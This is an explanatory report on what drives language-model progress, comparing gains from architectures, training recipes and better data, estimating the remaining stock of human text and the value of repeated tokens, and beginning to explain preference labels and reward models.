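The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19% of the Transformer's remaining avoidable loss, compared with 14% for the LSTM, so the gap between them widens as compute increases. When the team undid the main improvements to the Transformer since 2017, its curve kept nearly the same slope, which means those improvements reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any size.

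The second scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters, which replaced the recommendation, based on the 2020 scaling laws, to put most additional compute into larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the earlier recommendation wasted directly from the Chinchilla formula.

For a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as typical of a notable model in 2023, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with the early Transformer, a 3.7-fold gain from the corrected ratio and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings. The first two changes account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88%. On this account, software seemed to improve steadily because developers kept buying more compute, which increased the gains from two old ideas every year.

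The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. If developers add the same twofold efficiency improvement to ever larger Transformers, the efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

The estimate is weakest in its extrapolation, which extends the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves anchored to a measured result. With a less favourable anchor, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. The two changes still make up most of the total in these tests, so that finding is more secure than the total itself. Careful tuning might also improve the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs.

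### What this implies about data

The 88% is a share of the innovations Gundlach and colleagues counted, which exclude better data, so it does not show that data contributed little. They trained every model on the same web text and ran no experiments on data. They estimate from other papers that better datasets give a gain of at most a factor of 3, but they leave this out of the 3,360 because they consider it very uncertain. If data had given the full factor of 3, it would make up 12% of the enlarged total, measured in doublings.

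That factor could be too low. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of datasets that reports a tenfold gain for the best one, though most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, attribute a gain of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025 to data and 3.7 to model improvements.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they cover different periods. Most of the MIT total comes from the replacement of LSTMs, which had largely happened by 2019, so a study that starts with Transformers in 2019 excludes that gain. If data did contribute a factor of 12, it would account for about 23% of the total since the LSTM, measured in doublings, but most of the progress since 2019. Whether data has been the main source of software progress therefore depends on the starting year.

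The corrected ratio also required much more text. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the earlier advice implies training on about 43 billion tokens, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter about 210 billion, and the Chinchilla formula about 373 billion. Only developers who could find five to nine times as much text could get the 3.7-fold gain that the study counts as algorithmic.

Ho thinks that both better data and scale-dependent methods matter, but notes that capabilities kept improving over the year before the review without much growth in training compute. This favours data as the explanation for recent progress, because gains that depend on scale require growing training runs.

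### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, although compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated these figures, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

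This is better information than outsiders usually have, but it is about compute. Low totals show that capabilities advanced without enormous training runs, but not whether better methods or better data took their place, and researchers often call both "algorithmic progress". The curve of pretraining loss that Kaplan published with the statement doesn't settle this either, because better text and better methods can both lower the loss. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, where developers use many of the tasks and grading rules that experts write.

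The disclosure shows a weakness in the historical tables, which rely on outside estimates of compute for closed models. If those estimates are too high, the models were more efficient than the tables suggest. A constant overestimate would not change the yearly rate of progress, but one that grew over time would make software progress look slower than it was.

Laboratories can measure their own progress more directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the rumoured figures of tenfold a year come from comparing each new model with the scaling curve of the previous year's recipe. In an example with invented numbers, a 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations and the 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the laboratory would train the 2026 recipe with only the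 2025 budget of 10^25 operations. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5. The correction is modest because compute grew for only one year between the two recipes, whereas the MIT study compares designs across a decade. But a new recipe usually includes new data as well as new methods, and even this calculation combines their effects in a single figure.

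## Experiments that swap the data and keep the training recipe

An experimenter can separate the effects of data and methods by changing one and holding the other fixed. In August 2025, Beren Millidge proposed such an experiment to test the claim that most "algorithmic progress" is really progress in data.

### Millidge's argument

Millidge argues that forecasters should treat data as a third input alongside compute and algorithms. To support this, Millidge looks for changes in method large enough to explain the progress that compute doesn't, and finds two in roughly the three years before the essay, mid-training and reinforcement learning with automatic grading. Both depend heavily on having the right datasets. In Millidge's experience, other changes, such as the Muon optimiser, had minor effects compared with better data.

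The main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's datasets, which are larger and much closer to the abilities that benchmarks measure. Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 may well recall more obscure web text, such as forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. "Quality" in this argument therefore means how well the data fits the tasks that developers care about.

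Millidge also argues that a model the size of GPT-4, trained on GPT-3's dataset enlarged as needed, would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Nobody released such a model, so analysts can easily mistake the effect of better data for the effect of scale. Laboratories also pay large sums for expert-written material, which suggests that they find it valuable.

Millidge says the essay rests on experience in the field, not detailed measurements. The comparison with Qwen3 does not fully isolate the effect of data, because training on a larger dataset also takes more compute. The search for important algorithms covers only a few years, so it leaves out the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Millidge thinks methods had already begun to contribute more by 2025.

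The proposed test would use the same compute to train a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data. A recipe is everything about the training except the text, including the network design, the optimiser and the schedule of parameter adjustments. Millidge suggested the Pile, a public collection from 22 sources, as the older data and Qwen3's training set as the newer, and expected the datasets to account for most of the gains.

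### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Jerry Han ran a version of this test in September 2026. They chose one openly published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on much larger web crawls and was filtered more elaborately.

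Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. Chinchilla used about 59,000 times as much compute as the largest of these. For each combination of recipe and corpus, they varied the number of parameters and tokens to find how best to divide the budget between them. Every run used the same tokeniser. They tuned the learning rate (the size of the parameter adjustments) at a few settings and used a formula to set it for the rest.

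The models were trained on different texts, so comparing their loss on one fixed text would have been unfair. The researchers instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate a gain, they took the score an old recipe or corpus reached with a given budget and found the smallest budget with which a newer one matched it.

At 10^19 operations, the newer corpora gave a 12.0-fold gain, or 1.51-fold a year, and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year. Both gains are extrapolated beyond the measured curves. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model, did better than GPT-2's older recipe at smaller budgets but worse at the largest, and the Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han say that the results are sensitive to which recipe and corpus represent each year, and that their error bars leave out some of the uncertainty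 from imperfect tuning.

Tuning is a general problem in such comparisons. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) describes a set of reference models in which only the pretraining dataset changes between matched runs. The team chose its settings in trials on two datasets, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and did not retune them for the others, because separate tuning would mix the effect of the data with that of tuning effort. As a result, the datasets might rank differently with another tokeniser or architecture. Patel and Han's design reduces this risk by trying each corpus with several recipes.

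With a budget of 10^19 operations, the experiment also misses much of what methods contribute. Patel and Han point out that much research on methods has gone into keeping large runs stable and fitting them into memory. Small runs don't have these problems, so the solutions add nothing to the 3.7. The experiment leaves out post-training too, and Patel and Han think many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

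### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent, so a developer doesn't need a particular recipe to benefit from a better corpus. They trained 49 models, one for each pairing of recipe and corpus, using 3.16 × 10^18 operations each. A formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes both interactions and noise, which they can't separate because they ran each pairing only once.

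The compute gains are much less independent than the scores. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and corpus directly with the 2025 recipe and corpus, they found a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year. That is about 15-fold over six years (1.57^6), or about a third of the gain expected if the two were independent.

The newer recipes and corpora may partly fix the same weaknesses, or the recipes may help less at smaller budgets, since the 2025 pair needs only about 7 × 10^17 operations to match the old score. Both possibilities are consistent with the 88%, which describes average test scores across the whole grid, while the joint gain compares two corners of the grid in units of compute.

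Because the gains overlap, data's share depends on which change comes first. Patel and Han don't calculate shares, so the arithmetic below is this report's own. It uses logarithms so that each doubling of efficiency counts equally, and it assumes that both separate gains start from the 2019 pair.

| Order of the changes | Calculation | Data's share |
|---|---|---|
| New corpus first | ln 12.0 / ln 15 | 92% |
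| New corpus last | ln (15 / 3.7) / ln 15 | 52% |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | (92% + 52%) / 2 | 72% |

If the gains had been fully independent, data's share would have been 66% in either order. Patel and Han's error bars affect the result about as much as the order does. Moving the two yearly gains by one standard error in opposite directions gives Shapley values from 63% to 81%. Data therefore contributed more than recipes in this experiment, but a figure as exact as 72% would be misleading.

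### Better selection of existing text

The experiment provides little evidence about the value of new human writing. At roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 operations is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more tokens than that, so the larger size of the newer corpora can have contributed very little, and the 12-fold gain must come mainly from which pages they contain.

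Most of the corpora are selections from the same source, Common Crawl, and Patel and Han didn't test newly acquired sources, expert demonstrations or synthetic text. Their 12-fold gain therefore mostly reflects curation, and all of it draws on pages that people had written for other purposes. Later crawls also include pages that people wrote after 2019, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of those pages from the benefit of filtering.

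Of the corpora compared, the Pile most clearly added new kinds of material, including medical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents. It performed worse than a smaller set of Reddit links. Patel and Han explain that English multiple-choice benchmarks test little of what a model learns from patents or code. A benchmark of legal or programming work might have reversed the result, so the experiment probably understates the value of adding new kinds of text.

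Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could do much of this curation. An AI system could filter a crawl in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version whose model scores best. This needs compute and a good test, but no new human text. So even if better data caused most past gains in pretraining, further gains would not necessarily stop without new human text, and automation might speed them up for a time.

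It is uncertain how long that could last, because selection from a fixed stock of pages has a limit. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think that pretraining filtering is probably a one-time boost and that post-training data may be easier to expand and automate.

Filtering may also help larger models less, because they may learn from pages that are useless to a small one. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget must repeat it dozens of times. According to Patel and Han, that works worse than using a larger corpus of lower average quality. They add that frontier developers train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla ratio recommends, which makes this problem worse.

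Better training methods can get more out of repeated text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares recipes limited to 200 million tokens of text but with no limit on compute. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, worked as well as having 2.29 times as much text under the standard recipe. Combining it with the use of several models together raised the factor to 5.17. Noisy fits to larger datasets suggest that the advantage persists as the amount of text grows. A developer using these methods could filter more strictly before running short of text.

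### The cost of matching GPT-2

The best evidence for the effect of methods comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which the text and the chips stay the same. Contributors try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest started from a copy of GPT-2 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which took 45 minutes. By March 2026 the record was 1.43 minutes, 31 times as fast. *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's public code page, also tracks the text needed. One earlier record had already cut it from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, so methods replaced more than nine-tenths of the text.

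METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the contest's 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and newly invented ones 1.6-fold. Some of these ideas have also proved useful well outside the contest. The Muon optimizer, for instance, began there and later helped train large models such as Kimi K2.

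The 31-fold speedup in under two years is much larger than the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for recipes over six years, partly because contestants tune everything for one model size and one target. The contest's founder expects some of their tricks to fail at larger scale. Patel and Han used complete recipes that developers had published for general use. Their 3.7-fold figure may be too low for the best known methods, and the 31-fold figure is probably too high for the gains that would carry over to a frontier model.

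Cunningham and colleagues use a much larger figure. They credit algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. Parker Whitfill's analysis puts the speedup at 707-fold. According to METR, the speedup is measured on fixed hardware, so it excludes gains from faster chips but includes gains from software that uses the same chips better, for example through lower-precision arithmetic.

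However, the training text did change over the whole period. The contest accounts for a factor of 31 out of the total 707, which leaves a factor of about 23 between the original GPT-2 and Karpathy's copy. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a private collection of pages linked from Reddit, and probably went through it about ten times. Karpathy used newer web corpora and mostly went through them once.

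*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates the effect of these changes. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with under 10 billion tokens, while OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion. But much of this tenfold reduction came from avoiding repetition and choosing a better amount of text. Gundlach guesses that, for a dataset of the same size, better data quality improved efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Counted in doublings, this is 11% to 21% of the 707-fold speedup, or 35% if the full tenfold reduction is attributed to data.

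These shares are far below the 72% from the grid, partly because the tests differ. Whitfill's figure is based on loss, whereas Patel and Han used benchmark questions, and filters that favour educational pages may help most with such questions. Gundlach rejects the general claim that most progress comes from better data, but finds it more plausible for specialised benchmarks such as hard mathematics.

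Karpathy's newer project, nanochat, uses test scores to measure success and gives data a larger role. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports matching the largest GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original, a 600-fold fall in cost. Unlike the 707, this figure includes cheaper hardware. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes roughly divides the gain into four factors: 6-fold from hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimising the software for the chips and 8-fold from better data. Excluding hardware, better data would account for 45% of the gain, counted in doublings. Byrnes chose these numbers, rather than measuring them, to show that the factors could plausibly multiply to 600.

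A later change to nanochat comes closer to a direct swap. In March 2026 its contributors replaced the training corpus with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia. This cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The two previous improvements, which changed only the training method, had together saved 9%. Both corpora already existed, so this gain too came from choosing text better.

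AI agents have begun to compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, which gives a first indication of whether Greenblatt's automated researchers are feasible. In July, METR (2026) had several models try to improve on a record from March 2026. It estimated that each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour, and looked for the budget at which an agent stops being better value than a person. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which made real progress, that budget was at most about $3,000. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Stronger models have come out since July. The agents were improving training methods, but testing a new data filter takes the same cycle of making a change, training a small model and scoring it.

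### Magic's 50-fold gain

Experiments on small models don't show what happens in large training runs, and developers rarely publish comparisons at that scale. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) is an exception, although its results reflect both data and methods. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro (before any post-training) with about one-fiftieth of the compute. It measured loss on text it had kept out of its own training, including private code and recent research papers. A run ten times larger beat every openly available base model Magic tested.

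Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data curation, and doesn't say how much each contributed. But the gain over V4 Pro varies by subject. It is 120-fold on computer science papers, 48-fold on engineering, 29-fold on physics and 21-fold on mathematics. A better optimiser should help with all of these about equally. The sixfold spread therefore suggests that the choice of training text matters a good deal, especially as Magic says it favoured software and AI research over subjects such as local news.

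The comparison may also exaggerate the improvement in training technique. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on almost 700 tokens per active parameter, far above the ratio that minimises training compute. According to constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model trained at the best ratio could reach the same loss with about a third of the compute. This is only a rough estimate, because the constants come from an older type of network. Magic doesn't disclose its ratio, but if it was closer to the best one, that choice alone could account for a factor of up to three in its 50-fold gain.

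Magic tests each proposed change on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps it only if the trend suggests it will help at full scale. It found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. The 31-fold speedup in the contest and the 12-fold gain from better corpora may therefore not carry over to a model the size of V4 Pro, since both come from far smaller models.

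## The growth in training text and the stock that remains

Patel and Han trained each of their small models on a few billion tokens. Meanwhile, commercial developers increased their training text more than a thousandfold, from about 11 billion tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 to 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. The counts below come from Epoch AI's database of models and, for 2026, from *DeepSeek-V4* and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026).

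| Model | Date | Text (trillions of tokens) | Tokens per parameter in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 0.011 | 7 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 | 2 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | 400 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 1,636 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 | 1,308 |
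| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | 673 |

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. This is close to the growth from GPT-2 to Llama 3 in 2024, which was about fourfold a year. Growth has been slower since then, at least among developers who publish token counts. At 3.7-fold a year, datasets would have grown from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to about 205 trillion by April 2026. Qwen3 used 36 trillion in April 2025, and DeepSeek used slightly less a year later.

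Epoch AI's database lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss model released the same day. The larger figure would change this picture if correct, but it is so far above those for other 2025 models that it is probably an inference from estimated compute. Developers of closed models may also use much more text than they disclose.

### Why developers used so much more text

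Until 2022, developers spent most of their extra compute on larger models. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on about 270 billion tokens of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* calculates that Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla rule would have called for 11 trillion. The rule's publication in 2022 gave developers a strong reason to find more text.

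Most developers have since trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter so that their models take less compute to run. According to the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much text, or about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but running it would take half as much per token. The smaller model would save compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, and at that rate the smaller model would make up for its extra training compute in about three weeks.

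According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022. By August 2025, recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. These ratios are high partly because they count only active parameters. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 400 tokens per active parameter but 22 per parameter overall.

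More text also accounts for most of the growth in training compute. GPT-3's compute implies that it trained on about 295 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B used 123 times as much compute, with 53 times as many tokens and 2.3 times as many parameters. Measured in doublings, the extra tokens account for 83% of the increase. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and 3.7-fold annual growth in text would account for 81% of that on the same measure. If developers had kept to the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters throughout, the share would have been about half.

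After 2024, training on more text no longer always meant using more compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on twice as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B with about a quarter of the compute, because it uses far fewer parameters on each token.

### Unique, repeated and machine-written tokens

These totals overstate how much human writing the models learned from. Epoch AI's database is meant to count each piece of text once, according to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, but developers usually publish the number of tokens processed, including repeats.

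The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.73 passes. The total is more than 50% larger than Llama 3's published total, but the number of unique tokens is slightly smaller. Beam's developers made 2.3 passes over their code and 2.1 over their science and mathematics, but used only about 70% of their multilingual web text. They evidently had more ordinary text than they needed and too little of the kinds they valued most.

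Machine-written text also adds to the totals. Sirovatka and colleagues describe Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens as a mix of curated web text and synthetic data, some of which may rephrase existing pages. By contrast, *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes strict filters against AI-generated material in its mathematics and science data. The company also took fresh copies of the main code-hosting sites and collected more web pages containing code, which increased its unique code tokens by 28%. Human material did grow, but by far less than 3.7-fold a year.

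The amount of training text isn't always counted in the same unit. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to over 15 trillion with other recent models' tokenisers. Epoch AI's database also mixes words and tokens, so it lists DBRX, a model trained on 12 trillion tokens, at 9 trillion. Errors of 20 to 30% can change the order of models trained on similar amounts of text, but they are too small to hide a slowdown as large as the one since 2024.

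### What a repeated token is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, from 2023, remains the standard reference on repetition. Its team trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. The team replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

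D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that the team estimated at about 15. Four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 times as much as one pass, almost as much as four times the amount of unique text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much as one, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

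*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) finds that repetition loses its value sooner than the 2023 formula predicts. By that formula, repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as new ones after about 25 passes. The newer paper puts that point at four to five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes for models with 300. A second pass was worth 87 to 102% as much as new text. Chai and Xiong compared each repeated run with actual single-pass runs, which is more direct than inferring the value from a fitted formula. However, the models in this comparison had at most 361 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to large models.

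Too much repetition can also do harm, which the 2023 formula doesn't allow for. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss eventually rises when a model sees the same text too often, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) attributes such damage to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its particular text. Among the runs that Chai and Xiong could check, about a quarter of the models trained on repeated text did worse than a model that had seen the text once. They fitted a simple formula to the loss that repetition adds, compared with training on the same amount of new text:

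added loss = 0.0203 × [(R − 1) × N/U]^1.07

R is now the total number of passes and N the number of parameters, and the loss is in bits per byte of text. For a model with 100 million parameters that reads 2 billion tokens four times, the formula gives an added loss of 0.003, compared with 0.031 for a model ten times larger. Larger models therefore tolerate less repetition of the same text. In separate runs on 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion parameters.

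The best number of passes barely changes if the supply of text grows along with the model. The order of repetition also matters. Training on one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large increase.

Some kinds of training tolerate repetition better. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that when a model learns from long written-out reasoning, repeating the same examples can help more than adding new ones. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that diffusion language models gain more from repeated text than autoregressive models do. Developers can also add code to the training text. In the 2023 experiments, mixing Python code into English text could help as much as doubling the amount of text, even on tests that involved no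 code.

### How much usable text exists

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the remaining supply. It puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The researchers began with the size of Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers simulated the uncertainty in each number, which gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

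Most web text is of little use for training. From experiments with filtering, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10 to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They then multiplied the remainder by 3 to 5 because developers can train on the same text more than once. With middle values of 20% and about 4, the estimate falls from 510 trillion tokens to 400 trillion, the figure in the paper's main chart. The published summary gives a somewhat lower figure of 300 trillion, but both are well within the uncertainty.

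The headline number therefore includes each useful page about four times, and the unique text is only 75 to 100 trillion tokens. The results of Chai and Xiong support about the same range for the multiplier. If the passes after the first are on average worth half as much as the first, five passes are worth three times the unique text and ten passes are worth five and a half times.

The share that developers can use is less certain. Beam's developers kept 7.2 trillion unique tokens of web text. That is under 6% of the 130 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for Common Crawl, and below their range of 10 to 40% for the usable share. Developers may also leave out good pages, for example because of their language, so this is only weak evidence that the stock is smaller than Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

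Larger supplies exist but are hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Training on private messages would violate users' privacy, and competing companies hold the data. Even if one developer could use all of it, it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half at the growth rates the team assumed. Hiring people to write more is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

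### The forecast at the end of 2026

To predict when developers would use up the stock, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections. One extended the past growth of datasets, which they measured at 2.4-fold a year, and the other started from forecasts of training compute and assumed the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Their growth rate is lower than Epoch AI's later figure of 3.7-fold, partly because the two estimates cover different sets of models. The combined projections gave an 80% chance that models would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. Training at five times the Chinchilla ratio would bring the date forward to 2027, and training at 100 times the ratio would bring it forward to 2025.

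This replaced a gloomier forecast. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues had expected high-quality language data to run out before 2026. They had counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality because they assumed that books and scientific papers were much better than web pages. Later research showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than collections of books and papers, and that training on the same text a few times did little harm.

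Published token counts have grown more slowly than the 2024 forecast predicted. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have reached about 150 trillion by December 2026. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion, about a quarter of that and 12% of the estimated stock. This is mainly because training runs stayed smaller than expected. The team expected a run large enough to use the whole stock, at 5 × 10^28 operations, in 2028. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26. A run of 10^26 operations needs only 18 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, and 41 trillion at five times that ratio.

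The forecast of exhaustion may therefore be too early, but its basic argument still holds. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that Common Crawl grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock grows by 0 to 10% a year, which may be too high if people post less in public. If compute keeps rising fivefold a year, a stock several times larger would delay exhaustion by only a few years. After that, developers could still train larger models on the same text, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the gain before progress levelled off would at most equal that from about a hundredfold increase in ordinary training compute.

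A total for all text also doesn't show shortages of particular kinds. Beam's developers were already repeating code and mathematics while leaving some of their web pages unused. The limit for material like code and mathematics may have arrived well before 2028.

### Progress after text growth slowed

Progress in AI capabilities did not slow when the growth in training text did. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. These figures alone don't show that human text no longer matters much.

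The record shows that other inputs can replace additional text, at least for a couple of years. The scaling law predicts this for models already trained on a great deal of text. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, for example, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling its text would lower the loss by only 0.005, while doubling its parameters would lower it by 0.031. But cutting its text to the 11 billion tokens used for GPT-2 would raise the loss by 0.42, nearly 80 times the reduction from doubling the text. These figures are rough because they extrapolate to much higher ratios of text to parameters, but the contrast is large enough to hold despite this. A model can therefore gain little from another trillion tokens and still benefit greatly from those it already has.

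The slowdown also doesn't clearly show what would happen if human data stopped growing, because developers kept replacing weaker pages with better ones, and Zhipu AI added new code. Developers also bought tasks and demonstrations from experts for the later stages of training, which add very little to a total measured in trillions of tokens.

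## What human preference labels add

Preference labels make up a very small share of training tokens. Each one records which of two answers a rater preferred, so it carries at most one bit of information. But in 2022 OpenAI found that raters preferred the answers of a small model trained on such labels and some written demonstrations to those of a model more than a hundred times its size without this training.

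### From comparisons to training

Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than scores. In the example that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 but can still say which of two answers is more accurate. The reward model that learns from such choices is usually a language model that outputs a single number, the score, instead of text. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links the scores of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers the first:

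P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The formula then predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. The training penalty is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training lowers the average penalty over all pairs by raising the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. A reward model can therefore rank answers without showing whether any of them is good.

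Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

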